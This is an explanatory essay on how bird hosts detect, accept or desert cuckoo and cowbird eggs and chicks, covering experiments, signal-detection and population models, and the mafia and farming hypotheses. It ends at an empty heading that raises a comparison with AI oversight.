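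None of the young females that had incubated only brown eggs rejected her own egg when it was returned. They should have done so if a template were just a record of the first eggs a bird incubates. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the females may have learned their own eggs in the brief time before the researchers replaced them, or that females may have an inborn preference for learning eggs of roughly the right kind. So the experiment supports the idea that young females can learn to accept foreign eggs, but not that they can learn to reject their own.

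Biologists call it misimprinting when a bird learns a parasite's egg or chick as its own. Davies explains that a female whose first clutch contains a cuckoo's egg may include that egg in her template and accept eggs like it for the rest of her life. Some of the Nagano results look like misimprinting. Of 12 females that accepted a painted egg in their first nest of the season, nine accepted another in their next nest, though these may just have been more tolerant birds.

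Fixing the template at the first egg would reduce this risk, but it would also make a female more likely to reject her own later eggs. Young females would be most prone to this mistake because their eggs vary the most. Eggs varied markedly in shade within the clutches of 10 of 24 females with juvenile tail feathers and 7 of 40 without them. Mid-season females that accepted a painted egg had less variable clutches than those that rejected it, a result Lotem and colleagues call puzzling. Variation therefore doesn't seem to lead females to accept a foreign egg by making it harder to spot.

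Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, repeatedly added the same type of foreign egg to great reed warblers' nests and found a similar difference with age. Naive breeders accepted the eggs, while older ones became more discriminating as they laid. Experience of parasitism can also make hosts stricter, as it did with the grey bushchats. An experiment in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* confirmed that earlier experience also changes American robins' decisions.

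### When several eggs are foreign

Several foreign eggs are harder for a host to deal with than one, although a host with a good template should in principle be able to reject any number. Cuckoo finches often lay more than one egg in the same nest, and in 2013 Stevens, Troscianko and Spottiswoode tested how this affects tawny-flanked prinias. The prinias compared eggs with a template, but as the share of foreign eggs in the clutch rose, they became less likely to reject them, and an egg had to differ more from their own before they rejected it.

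This makes sense if a prinia is unsure exactly what her own eggs look like. One odd egg among three similar ones is suspicious, but two odd eggs that resemble each other could mean her own eggs vary more than she remembers. A cuckoo finch that lays again in the same nest therefore also makes her earlier egg safer.

Great reed warblers in Hungary show a similar weakness. They reject about a third of cuckoo eggs, and *Foreign egg retention by avian hosts in repeated brood parasitism*, by Moskat, Hauber and colleagues, reports that the warblers reject a single foreign egg more often than several. At Nagano, older females of the same species threw out four foreign eggs as readily as one. Those eggs were dark brown and looked nothing like a warbler's, so even a rough template would have been enough to identify them, whereas cuckoo eggs in Hungary are much better copies.

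A common cuckoo gains little by laying twice in one nest, because only one of her chicks could survive there. But different females sometimes choose the same nest. Davies reports that a second cuckoo visited 14 percent of the parasitised reed warbler nests at his study site.

*Patterns and coevolutionary consequences of repeated brood parasitism* found that individual females in three populations of two cowbird host species encountered cowbirds repeatedly during their lives. Both cowbirds and hosts tend to return to the same places, so some females face a higher risk than others. In the study's model, this makes learning to reject eggs less worthwhile when parasitism is very harmful. A female in a high-risk place is more likely to learn from a clutch that contains a foreign egg, and she also has the greatest need for an accurate template of her own eggs later.

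### Two rules for accepting a chick

Even hosts that notice small differences between eggs feed an enormous cuckoo chick, whose mouth is a much brighter red than their own chicks'. Davies reports that they also accept any other foreign chick a researcher puts in the nest.

In 1993 Lotem proposed that a host could do worse by learning to recognise its chicks than by accepting any chick in its nest. A host that learns would use its first brood to learn what its chicks look like, then reject chicks that look different in later years. If a cuckoo parasitises that first brood, the cuckoo is the only chick left to learn from, and the host will then reject its own chicks for life.

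A simplified version of the calculation shows why this matters so much. Let x be the number of young in an unparasitised brood and p the chance that a brood contains a cuckoo chick. Let v be what the host gains by rejecting that chick. The host has already lost its own eggs, so v includes only the effort it saves and perhaps the chance of another clutch.

In each year after the first, a host that accepts every chick can expect (1 − p)x young. A host that learned from its own chicks does slightly better, with (1 − p)x + pv. But a host that learned from a cuckoo gets nothing, because it rejects its own young in good years and raises the cuckoo in bad ones. Since a share 1 − p of hosts learn correctly, the learning rule gives an average of

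(1 − p)[(1 − p)x + pv].

Subtracting what the accepting host gets leaves

p(1 − p)(v − x).

Learning is therefore better only if v is greater than x, so removing a cuckoo chick would have to be worth more than a whole healthy brood. This is true at any parasitism rate p, because the chance that a host learns correctly and later gets a cuckoo, (1 − p)p, equals the chance that it learns wrongly and later has a clean nest, p(1 − p). The comparison therefore depends only on how much the host gains in the first case and loses in the second. Even a great reed warbler that can always nest again gains a little less than a full brood by removing a cuckoo chick, since second clutches are slightly smaller.

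The result is different if the parasite grows up beside the host's own chicks. A host with a parasite in its first brood learns both kinds of chick and later accepts both. It can no longer detect the parasite, but it does no worse than a host that accepts every chick.

Suppose that parasites reach 20 percent of broods, a clean brood has four young, and removing a lone cuckoo chick is worth one. Suppose also that a host raises two of its own beside a more tolerable parasite, or three if it removes the parasite. The expected numbers of young in each later year are:

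| | Cuckoo chick grows up alone | Parasite grows up with host chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Host accepts any chick | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| Host learned from a clean first brood | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Host learned from a parasitised first brood | 0 | 3.60 |
| Average for hosts that learn | 2.72 | 3.76 |

This also explains why learning works for eggs: a young female sees most of her own eggs alongside the cuckoo's and learns both.

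The argument assumes that a host whose first brood contains only a foreign chick will learn to reject its own chicks. The Nagano experiment tested for the same effect with eggs and did not find it. Young females that incubated brown clutches still accepted their own eggs. If an inborn preference protected them, and birds have a similar preference for their own chicks, a parasitised first brood would do much less lasting damage, and learning could be the better rule after all. The argument also assumes that a host never revises what it learned in its first year.

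Its predictions about other parasites have mixed support. Learning should benefit hosts that raise parasites beside their own chicks, and rejection by those hosts should lead to better mimicry. African *Vidua* finches grow up alongside the chicks of their finch hosts, and their young do closely copy the host chicks' mouth colours and patterns. Davies notes that parasite chicks are more likely to resemble the host's when they share a nest. But hosts of such parasites seldom reject the chicks, according to Lawes and Marthews (2003). The risk of misimprinting on a lone parasite chick can't explain why most cowbird hosts accept the parasite, since they raise it with their own young.

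Perhaps selection for chick rejection is weak. At Nagano, cuckoos laid in about 15 percent of nests and hosts rejected 61.5 percent of the cuckoo eggs, so only about 6 percent of nests would have held a cuckoo chick. A host with a cuckoo chick has also already lost its own brood, so it has less to save. Lotem and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Nearly all the females in their study could reject a very odd egg, and Lotem and colleagues think a population with such widespread egg rejection ability should have evolved at least some chick rejection, unless rejecting a cuckoo chick brings very little benefit.

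### One chick that sounds like a brood

A cuckoo chick still needs enough food after its host accepts it. Reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo chick at about the same rate as an average brood of their own, although it shows them only one mouth.

Size alone does not explain how much food a cuckoo chick gets. Davies, Kilner and Noble put single blackbird or song thrush chicks in reed warblers' nests. These chicks weighed as much as a cuckoo chick, but the warblers fed them less. When the researchers played a cuckoo chick's begging calls from a loudspeaker beside the nest while the blackbird or thrush was begging, the warblers brought as much food as they would to a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

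A single reed warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, and a whole brood makes about 3.6 calls a second. A cuckoo chick makes 5.6 calls a second, each much like a warbler's, so it sounds like a nest full of hungry warblers. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. When recordings were played beside ordinary warbler broods, the parents brought more food in response to the calls of a cuckoo or a brood, but not to those of a single warbler chick, so noise from the loudspeaker alone does not explain the increase.

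Davies concludes that reed warblers decide how much food to bring from both what they see and what they hear. A cuckoo chick shows them too few open mouths but makes up for it by calling more. This explains how the cuckoo gets enough food, but not why the warblers accept it, since they also accepted a blackbird chick that called much too slowly, though they fed it less.

A warbler's own chicks don't call faster to get more food, probably because a chick with three siblings would have to share the extra food while doing all the extra calling. A lone cuckoo gets everything its calls bring in. Still, the cuckoo doesn't ask for as much as its hosts could deliver. Warblers will work harder for a while if researchers enlarge their brood, but Davies suggests that a cuckoo might suffer if it relied on a feeding rate its foster parents couldn't keep up.

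Cuckoo begging calls can also work on birds that common cuckoos don't parasitise. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes earlier work in which the calls made red-winged blackbirds, a North American species, feed their young more often. The calls probably exploit a general habit of feeding noisier broods more. But according to its title, the study itself found that the calls reduced parental care in a host that the parasite seldom uses, so not every bird responds the same way.

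Some cuckoo chicks adjust their calls to the host. Superb fairy-wrens usually raise the chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, and newly hatched cuckoos sound like fairy-wren chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved some of these cuckoo chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, they changed the length and pitch range of their calls over the following days until they closely resembled a thornbill chick's. A female can therefore lay in an unusual host's nest and still produce a chick that comes to match the calls of that host's young.

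This flexibility has limits. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that fledgling cuckoos raised by brown babblers, their main host, sounded like young brown babblers. Most of those raised by blackcap babblers, a less common host, did not sound like young blackcap babblers. One closely matched one of that host's calls, so imitation seems possible. The others may have been unable to learn the calls, or may not have needed to because blackcap babblers feed chicks that sound wrong.

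### Hosts that do reject chicks

The superb fairy-wren is the best-known exception to Lotem's argument. Its cuckoo chicks grow up alone, so by that argument fairy-wrens should accept any chick. They accept foreign eggs but sometimes abandon a cuckoo chick to starve. Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, describe earlier work showing that females are more likely to reject a chick when adult cuckoos are in the area. Females that have never raised a brood make more mistakes and correctly reject fewer cuckoos.

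Experience also affects whether fairy-wrens recognise an adult cuckoo. Langmore and colleagues showed a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo to fairy-wrens at four sites around Canberra, all within 3.5 kilometres of one another. At the two sites where cuckoos were common, the fairy-wrens mobbed the specimen intensively and gave a whining call that seems to summon others. At the two where cuckoos were rare, they reacted little more than they did to a harmless honeyeater, though birds that had met cuckoos before mobbed the specimen more than those that hadn't. Genes can't easily explain the difference between sites so close together, so fairy-wrens probably have to learn to recognise cuckoos.

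So an inexperienced female may not know what her own chicks are like, and she may not recognise the cuckoo whose presence should make her suspicious. The researchers couldn't say which of these explains her poor decisions about chicks.

Fairy-wrens can avoid Lotem's trap if they judge chicks by something other than the appearance of their first brood. Earlier researchers identified one such cue, a chick alone in the nest, as a cuckoo chick is once it has emptied the nest. A fairy-wren needs no template to notice this. But its own brood can also shrink to one chick, so a parent that relied only on this cue would sometimes abandon its own young.

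Another cue is the begging call. Fairy-wren mothers call to their eggs, and the embryos learn part of this call before they hatch. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* describes this part as a password that the chicks later include in their begging. The parents feed a brood that gives the password and may abandon one that doesn't. Because the parents already know the call, a cuckoo in their first brood can't corrupt their standard, as it could if they learned to recognize their young from the first chicks they saw.

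A cuckoo embryo in the same nest may also hear the mother, so the password is useful only if the cuckoo learns it less well or has less time to learn it. It also isn't clear how the password fits with the finding that newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos already sound like fairy-wrens. The cuckoos may make a general fairy-wren call without matching the particular mother's, just as cuckoo finch eggs often resemble the host species' eggs without matching those of the particular female.

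Gerygones, small Australian songbirds that host bronze-cuckoos, throw the living cuckoo chick out of the nest, so some hosts can clearly tell a cuckoo chick from their own, even though the cuckoo chick would normally grow up alone. Lotem's calculation rules out only one way of doing this, in which a host learns what its chicks look like from its first brood and keeps that standard for life. A host could instead be born knowing what its chicks look like, or learn over several broods before it starts to reject any.

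Parasites seem to have responded to chick rejection much as they did to egg rejection. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* cites work showing that some parasite chicks have evolved skin the same colour as the host's chicks. Matching skin would help a bronze-cuckoo whose host inspects newly hatched chicks, but would do little for a common cuckoo, whose hosts accept chicks of any appearance.

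### Deserting a chick without recognising it

Reed warblers sometimes abandon cuckoo chicks, although they seem unable to recognise them. In a population in the south-east Czech Republic, they deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks. *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host* (Grim, 2006) tested three possible reasons. The cuckoo's demand for food might exhaust the parents, they might respond to having a single chick, or they might stop feeding after a certain time. Reed warbler chicks usually leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, while a cuckoo chick needs about 18.

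To separate these explanations, Grim swapped broods of different ages between nests, using only reed warbler chicks. Parents given younger chicks had to care for a brood for longer than normal, and parents given older chicks for less time. The swapped broods differed in age by four to five days on average. Some had four chicks and others had one. A single chick needs less than half as much food as a normal brood, even if its parents have to feed it for several extra days.

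The parents deserted 6 of the 27 broods that needed extra time and none of the 78 others. Among the broods that needed extra time, they deserted single chicks (3 of 14) about as often as broods of four (3 of 13), so exhaustion can't easily explain the desertions. They never deserted a single chick that needed a normal period of care, so the cue wasn't that a chick was alone. They had usually fed the new brood for three to six days before giving up, so they were probably not reacting to the sudden change in the chicks' appearance.

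The remaining explanation is that some reed warblers stop caring for a brood that has been in the nest too long, which requires no template of what a chick should look like. This response may depend on hormones. In pied flycatchers, a hormone linked to parental care stays high for a fixed period after incubation begins and then falls, even if researchers have delayed hatching and the eggs are still in the nest.

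The evidence for a time limit is good, but it rests on six desertions. Grim stopped adding nests at that point to avoid causing more chicks to starve, so the desertion rate of 22 percent is imprecise. The comparison between single chicks and broods of four is also too small to rule out some effect of exhaustion. The limit varies widely between birds. Most pairs fed the delayed broods until the chicks left the nest, and some fed them for longer than other pairs had fed their broods before deserting.

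Parents deserted warbler broods after about 12 days of care but real cuckoo chicks at about 14.6 days. Grim suggests that the cuckoo's begging may persuade parents to feed it for longer. A cuckoo chick is also several times heavier than a warbler chick, so it may survive longer after they stop feeding it. If exhaustion caused desertion, parents should have deserted the cuckoo sooner, because it outweighs a whole brood of warblers by the age of eight or nine days.

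A time limit avoids the main danger in Lotem's argument, because a host that doesn't learn what its chicks look like can't learn the wrong thing. It also seems to cause few mistakes, since parents deserted none of the 78 broods that needed normal or shortened care, although a sample of that size can't exclude an error rate of up to about 4 percent. A host that deserts a two-week-old cuckoo doesn't get its own brood back, but it avoids feeding the cuckoo for another week in the nest and two to three weeks after it leaves.

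Mimicry would not help a cuckoo against this defence. Its feet are too weak for it to leave the nest before about 16 or 17 days, and Grim thinks cuckoos in reed warbler nests already grow as fast as the parents can feed them. If so, a cuckoo can't evolve to leave the nest within the warblers' normal period of care, and a time limit could eventually make reed warblers unsuitable as hosts. That has not happened in the Czech population, where foster parents kept feeding 48 of the 57 cuckoo chicks.

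## Is acceptance a failure of detection or the best response?

Many hosts, like the dunnock, accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Davies reports that cuckoos parasitise dunnocks about as often as they parasitise the British hosts that reject odd eggs.

Biologists have two main explanations for why some hosts accept parasitic eggs. According to the evolutionary lag hypothesis, these hosts would do better to reject the eggs, but a better defence hasn't yet had time to evolve. According to the equilibrium hypothesis, they accept the eggs because rejecting them would do the hosts more harm. A parasite could also cause that harm itself, by destroying the nests of hosts that reject its eggs.

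### Too little time

Davies collected the results of experiments in which researchers put eggs unlike the host's into the nests of 109 species. He called a species an acceptor if it rejected fewer than about a quarter of the eggs, and a rejecter if it rejected more than three quarters.

| | Cowbird hosts (the Americas) | Cuckoo hosts (Europe and Africa) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptors | 27 (53%) | 15 (26%) |
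| Intermediate | 5 (10%) | 17 (29%) |
| Rejecters | 19 (37%) | 26 (45%) |

The comparison is rough because researchers used different model eggs for different species, and a single figure per species leaves out differences between populations, such as the reed warblers at Wicken Fen and Llangorse. But cowbird hosts are clearly more likely to be acceptors and less likely to be intermediate.

The lag hypothesis attributes the extra acceptors to the cowbird's recent spread. The brown-headed cowbird has spread through North America in the last two hundred years, as people cleared the forests, and must have met many new hosts. Songbirds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs, so a new host probably starts out accepting too. Lag can also explain why so few cowbird hosts are intermediate. Cowbirds parasitise more nests than cuckoos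 do, so once rejection appears in a host it should spread quickly, and researchers are less likely to find the species while only some of its members reject.

Hosoi and Rothstein (2000), in *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*, tested the effect of history more directly. Cowbirds prefer open country and seldom go deep into forests, so hosts in open country have lived with them for a long time. Forest hosts met large numbers of cowbirds only when people broke up the forests. In records from 60 populations of 35 species, open-country hosts deserted parasitised nests more often than forest hosts did. The open-country species that lose most to a cowbird also deserted most, but there was no such relationship among forest hosts. The lag hypothesis predicts this pattern, since only hosts with a long history of parasitism have had time to adjust to how much they lose to a cowbird. Differences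 in predation, parasitism rate, length of the season and ancestry didn't account for the result.

However, this evidence is about desertion, not egg recognition. Cowbird eggs are easy to tell from those of nearly all these hosts, yet few hosts, if any, desert because of the egg. Those that desert may be reacting to the adult cowbird. Hosoi and Rothstein infer that egg recognition is harder to evolve than a greater readiness to desert, so even a host with a long history of parasitism might lack it. That may be true, but it makes the lag explanation hard to refute, because a missing mutation could explain acceptance in any host, however long it has lived with the parasite.

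Some hosts have started to reject more foreign eggs within a few years. Magpies in Spain did so while the share of their nests parasitised by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40 to 60 percent, and azure-winged magpies in Japan did so after common cuckoos began to use their nests. These hosts could be evolving better defences, or individual birds could be responding to a greater risk of parasitism, as at Wicken Fen, which wouldn't require any evolution.

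### How rejection can undermine itself

*Modeling the population dynamics of a cuckoo-host association* (Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues, 1993) showed how the share of rejecters in a host population could settle below 100%. *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites* (Takasu, 1999) gives a plainer account of the model. It has one cuckoo population and one host population, and each host inherits the trait of accepting or rejecting cuckoo eggs. An acceptor loses its whole brood if a cuckoo lays in its nest. A rejecter saves most of its brood, but loses a little to mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg. The two do equally well at the cuckoo density that corresponds to the critical parasitism rate worked out earlier.

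Suppose every host accepts. The cuckoos multiply until they pass the critical density, and any rejecters then raise more young than acceptors and spread. But a cuckoo can't breed in a rejecter's nest, so as rejecters spread, the cuckoos decline, and so does the advantage of rejecting. If nearly every host rejected, cuckoos would be so rare that acceptors, which never reject their own eggs by mistake, would do better and increase again. The population settles at a mixture of the two, with cuckoos at the critical density.

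A simplified version, which ignores changes in the number of hosts, shows how large each group should be. Suppose a female cuckoo lays n eggs a season and needs hosts to accept m of them to replace herself over her life. If a share R of hosts reject every cuckoo egg, cuckoo numbers hold steady when n(1 − R) = m, so

R = 1 − m/n.

If a female cuckoo needs two accepted eggs a season and can find four nests, the proportion of hosts that are rejecters, R, should be half. If hosts are plentiful enough for her to find eight, it should be three quarters. R gets closer to 1 as hosts become more common but never reaches it, and if she can find only two nests, rejection doesn't spread. Takasu's full model gives the same pattern. In the simplified version, the harm done by mistaken rejections determines how common cuckoos are when the population settles, but doesn't affect R.

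Takasu (1998), in *Why Do All Host Species Not Show Defense Against Avian Brood Parasitism*, extended the model to a parasite that uses several hosts without preference, roughly as a cowbird does. Each host has its own critical rate of parasitism, above which rejecting eggs is better than accepting them. Suppose this rate is 5 percent of nests for host A, 15 percent for host B and 30 percent for host C. If parasitism settles at 15 percent, A should consist entirely of rejecters, C entirely of acceptors, and B of a mixture. Only one host can be mixed, because the parasitism rate can't equal two different critical rates at once. Host C still does best to accept, even though it goes on losing young to cowbirds indefinitely.

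This model offers another explanation for the table above. Each cuckoo lineage mostly uses one host, so cuckoo hosts should show every degree of rejection, while cowbird hosts should mostly show either complete rejection or none. The explanation doesn't require any difference in how long the hosts have had to evolve.

The lag and equilibrium explanations also differ on how fast rejection spreads. Davies and a colleague had calculated that rejection would take several thousand years to spread through a host population if the parasitism rate stayed constant. In Takasu's model it takes less than several hundred years, and he argues that the rate is unlikely to stay constant while rejection spreads. He concludes that most cuckoo hosts are close to equilibrium. But he accepts that, even at this faster speed, hosts that met the cowbird only in the last two centuries may still be lagging.

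Real hosts don't fit Takasu's model neatly. Nearly all the female great reed warblers at Nagano could reject an egg that looked very different from their own, so Lotem and colleagues think the population has few true acceptors, if any. They also favour an equilibrium explanation for acceptance, but in their version the same bird tolerates odd eggs while it learns what its own look like and becomes stricter later. Takasu expects his main result to hold even if hosts behave flexibly.

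A more serious difficulty is that parasitism should settle near the critical rate but seems to be far above it in some places, as Stokke and colleagues found for great reed warblers in Hungary. Øien and colleagues report that for Czech reed warblers, accepting always did much more harm than rejecting. Acceptance may persist in these places because acceptors keep arriving from areas without cuckoos. Takasu's model leaves out migration, which Takasu mentions as something to add.

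### Hosts that can't reject, or can afford not to

Some hosts may accept a parasitic egg because they have no good alternative. A cowbird host whose bill is too small to eject the egg may do better to accept it than to desert the nest if nest sites are scarce or food is running out, as long as it can raise some of its own young beside the cowbird. Takasu notes that cowbird hosts that reject eggs tend to be larger than those that accept them, which fits the equilibrium hypothesis if rejecting is harder for small birds.

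According to Davies, size had the opposite effect in Hosoi and Rothstein's comparison, where larger open-country hosts defended themselves less, because a cowbird chick does them less harm. The two findings are compatible, since Hosoi and Rothstein counted desertion, which doesn't require a strong bill.

In parts of Australia, breeding seasons can last five months, so a host that loses a whole brood can make up for it. A pair of splendid fairy-wrens that has raised a first brood is less likely to breed again that year, because the young stay on the territory and it can hold only so many. A pair that raised a cuckoo instead still has time for a brood of its own, and may end the year with as many young as its neighbours. Davies objects that the pair would still save itself trouble by rejecting the egg. But when accepting does so little harm, even a very small disadvantage to rejecting would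 make accepting the better response.

### Parasites that punish rejection

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi proposed what biologists call the mafia hypothesis, that a parasite might return to check on its egg and destroy the nest if the egg was gone. This can explain acceptance only in hosts that raise some of their own young alongside the parasite. A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its own brood anyway, so it would do better to desert and try again. Lotem and colleagues looked for retaliation by common cuckoos at Nagano and found no sign of it. Of 21 nests from which the warblers or the researchers had removed the cuckoo's egg, 14 succeeded, compared with 20 of 44 undisturbed nests.

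Great spotted cuckoos are better candidates, since magpies can raise some of their own chicks alongside the cuckoo. In 1995 Soler and colleagues tested this by removing cuckoo eggs from magpie nests. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, report that those nests suffered more predation than control nests. Davies treats the result as evidence that magpies can do better by accepting cuckoo eggs, but the experiment did not establish that cuckoos destroyed the nests.

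Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tried to identify what was destroying nests. They studied prothonotary warblers in Illinois, small songbirds that nest in holes and accept cowbird eggs. They put nest boxes on greased poles to keep out other predators, and could make the entrance too small for a cowbird. In earlier years, nearly all nests in such boxes had succeeded, with or without a cowbird egg. When the researchers removed cowbird eggs from 50 nests in 2002, only 60 percent succeeded. Over the next four years, they compared 182 nests in five groups.

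| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds get in? | Nests | Nests destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Left in the nest | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Removed by researchers | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

Nests that lost their cowbird egg and stayed open to cowbirds produced 60 percent fewer warblers than nests that kept it. Removing the egg did no harm when cowbirds couldn't get back in, so handling the nest wasn't the cause. Nobody watched cowbirds destroy the open nests, but the evidence that they did is strong. They also never touched 17 unparasitised nests that warblers started late in the season, after the cowbirds had stopped laying there.

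The cowbirds seem to have benefited. Twenty females that lost a nest in this way built another, and cowbirds laid in 85 percent of these new nests, compared with 36 percent of other nests at the time. This suggests a rival explanation called farming, in which a parasite destroys a nest that is no use to it so that the host will lay again. Farming would account for the 20 percent of unparasitised nests that cowbirds destroyed. Hoover and Robinson think cowbirds both farm and retaliate, because they destroyed nests much more often when one of their eggs had gone missing.

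That comparison doesn't quite settle the matter, because cowbirds had already found all 46 nests from which the researchers took a cowbird egg, but may never have found some of the 72 without one. Farming cowbirds that revisit nests they know would produce a similar difference. Under either explanation, a nest that has lost its cowbird egg is in more danger than one that still has it, so it matters little to the warbler which is right.

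Clear evidence of farming is also scarce. *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings* states that earlier studies had found it only in the brown-headed cowbird, and only at the egg stage. *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* adds cases from two Asian hosts. The cuckoos removed nestlings without eating them, which makes hunger an unlikely motive. One ejected chick crawled back into its nest, which was on the ground, and its parents went on feeding it until it fledged.

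Not all cowbirds punish rejection, either. Turner and colleagues went through 22 years of records on dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had taken cowbird eggs out of 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests without the cowbird egg did better. Only five of the 46 nests that kept it fledged any juncos, so these birds had little to gain by accepting. The records didn't come from a planned experiment, and they included no comparison group of nests that lost a junco egg instead. Cowbirds had also reached the area only in the 1960s. Six nests showed possible signs of cowbird attacks, so a few females may destroy nests even if most don't.

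Retaliation is puzzling from the parasite's side as well, since its egg is already lost. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, found that retaliation can evolve if hosts learn from it. A host that rejects an egg, loses its nest and then accepts the next egg rewards the parasite for coming back. According to the Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*, hosts must be able to learn and parasites must visit the same nests more than once for this to happen.

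In the model, retaliation rises and falls in cycles and never settles. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* describes a similar cycle in earlier models, in which retaliation spreads when many hosts reject. These models show that retaliation can benefit the parasite, but they don't show that any particular host accepts because of it. Prothonotary warblers accept cowbird eggs, and the researchers did all the rejecting in the experiment, so it couldn't show whether punishment changes a warbler's behaviour.

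### Why the contest is uneven

In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that the two sides of an evolutionary contest may be under very different selection pressure. In the example behind their "life-dinner principle", a rabbit runs for its life, while the fox chasing it runs only for its dinner. A cuckoo is in the rabbit's position because all its ancestors were accepted by a host, whereas many of a reed warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo.

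A cuckoo whose eggs were always rejected would have no descendants, but a reed warbler that accepts every egg can lose little. Where cuckoos parasitise 6 percent of nests, a pair that accepts everything keeps an average of 0.94 × 4 = 3.76 eggs from a clutch of four. A pair that removed every cuckoo egg and never made a mistake would also save three eggs in each parasitised nest, for an average of 3.94. Perfect detection would therefore save only about 5 percent more eggs, and less than 1 percent more where cuckoos parasitise 1 percent of nests.

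The imbalance in pressure depends on how common the parasite is and how hosts behave. At 60 percent parasitism, perfect detection would more than double the number of eggs a warbler keeps. A host as tolerant as the dunnock puts little pressure on the cuckoo. Unequal pressure fits both explanations for acceptance, because it can slow the evolution of a worthwhile defence or leave the host with so little to gain that a defence would do more harm than good.

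### How much should each side invest?

Signal detection models usually treat the overlap between the host's eggs and the parasite's as given and solve for the threshold. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, let the overlap depend on how much each side invests. In their model, the host parent can invest in sharper senses or better learning, its young in being distinctive, and the parasite in confusing the parent, but every investment has a drawback for the one making it.

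Let E be the combined effort that goes into correct recognition and F the parasite's effort against it. Leaving out a small constant, the chance that the parent favours its own young over the parasite is

p = E / (E + F).

Let T be what the host's young gain from correct recognition, and S what the parasite gains from a mistake. Each player should add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For the young this means TF/(E + F)² = 1, and for the parasite SE/(E + F)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives E/F = T/S, and therefore

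p = T / (T + S).

If the parasite stands to gain three times as much as the host's young, the parent should decide correctly only a quarter of the time. The amount the parent stands to lose doesn't change this fraction, because when a parent with more at stake invests more, its young invest less by the same amount.

Sheehan and Reeve next allow for how often each player is in the contest. A parasite always is, at least at first, because it always starts life in a host's nest. The host's young are in it only if a parasite has reached their nest. If j is the parasite's rate divided by the young's, and k is S/T, the result becomes

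p = 1 / (1 + jk).

With equal stakes and half the nests parasitised, j is 2 and p is one third. With 6 percent parasitised, j is about 17 and p is about 6 percent. This quantifies the life-dinner principle and implies that poor detection can itself be an equilibrium. Unlike a host in the threshold models, which may notice an odd egg and keep it, the host here can't recognise the egg because that ability would take too many resources to develop.

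The model fits chicks better than eggs. An egg can't adjust its effort when its mother becomes more attentive. The same female produces the egg's pattern and later judges it, so her own stake should matter. In the model, it does matter if the young invest nothing, but Sheehan and Reeve set that case aside. The model also leaves out the risk of rejecting one's own young in a nest with no parasite.

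The model's predictions also look too pessimistic for some hosts. Chaffinches and bramblings in Norway throw out most foreign eggs, although cuckoos hardly ever parasitize them. Under the formula, hosts parasitized so rarely should recognize foreign eggs very poorly. However, researchers' test eggs may be easier to spot than those of a parasite that has evolved to fool the host. The model also doesn't cover a cuckoo chick that has already emptied the nest, since the parent then has no young of its own to compare it with. Sheehan and Reeve suggest that this lack of comparison may be one reason such chicks look so unlike the host's.

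### Telling the explanations apart

Some evidence fits more than one explanation. The cuckoo's favourite hosts in Europe reject fewer eggs than the hosts it seldom uses, for instance. Lag predicts this if cuckoos move on from hosts that have caught up. But as Lotem and colleagues point out, cuckoos should prefer hosts that accept, whatever the reason for it. Other observations discriminate better:

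| If a host accepts because of | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Lag | Parasitism stays well above the critical rate, and even experienced birds in great danger keep eggs that they could easily remove |
| Equilibrium | Parasitism is near or below the critical rate, or the birds reject more when danger rises |
| A physical limit | The birds peck at the foreign egg but keep it, and remove one that is easier to break or lift |
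| Retaliation | Nests without the parasite's egg fail more often, but only if the parasite can return, and birds that have lost a nest this way accept the next egg |

Comparing hosts can also help distinguish equilibrium from lag. If cowbird hosts are at equilibrium, Takasu expects the species with the lowest critical rates to reject most. If they are lagging because they lack the genes to reject, rejection shouldn't follow the critical rates. For cuckoos, Davies proposes testing whether the host-specific lineages that differ least genetically from the others, which should be the youngest, lay eggs that match their hosts' eggs least well and have the least discriminating hosts, as lag predicts. When he wrote in 1999, researchers had not found any genetic differences between the lineages.

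By these tests, the experiments at Wicken Fen and Llangorse suggest that reed warblers accept at least partly because the risk is low.

For the dunnock, evolutionary lag seems more likely. The cuckoo's spotted egg should be easy to tell from the dunnock's plain blue ones, so the risk of rejecting its own egg by mistake is a poor reason for the host to accept the cuckoo's. A host that loses its whole brood to the cuckoo also has nothing to gain by giving in to threats. If cuckoos parasitize only a few percent of dunnock nests, as they do with British reed warblers, even a perfect defence would increase a pair's output by about 5 percent at most, so it could take a long time to spread.

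## How far does the comparison with AI oversight hold?

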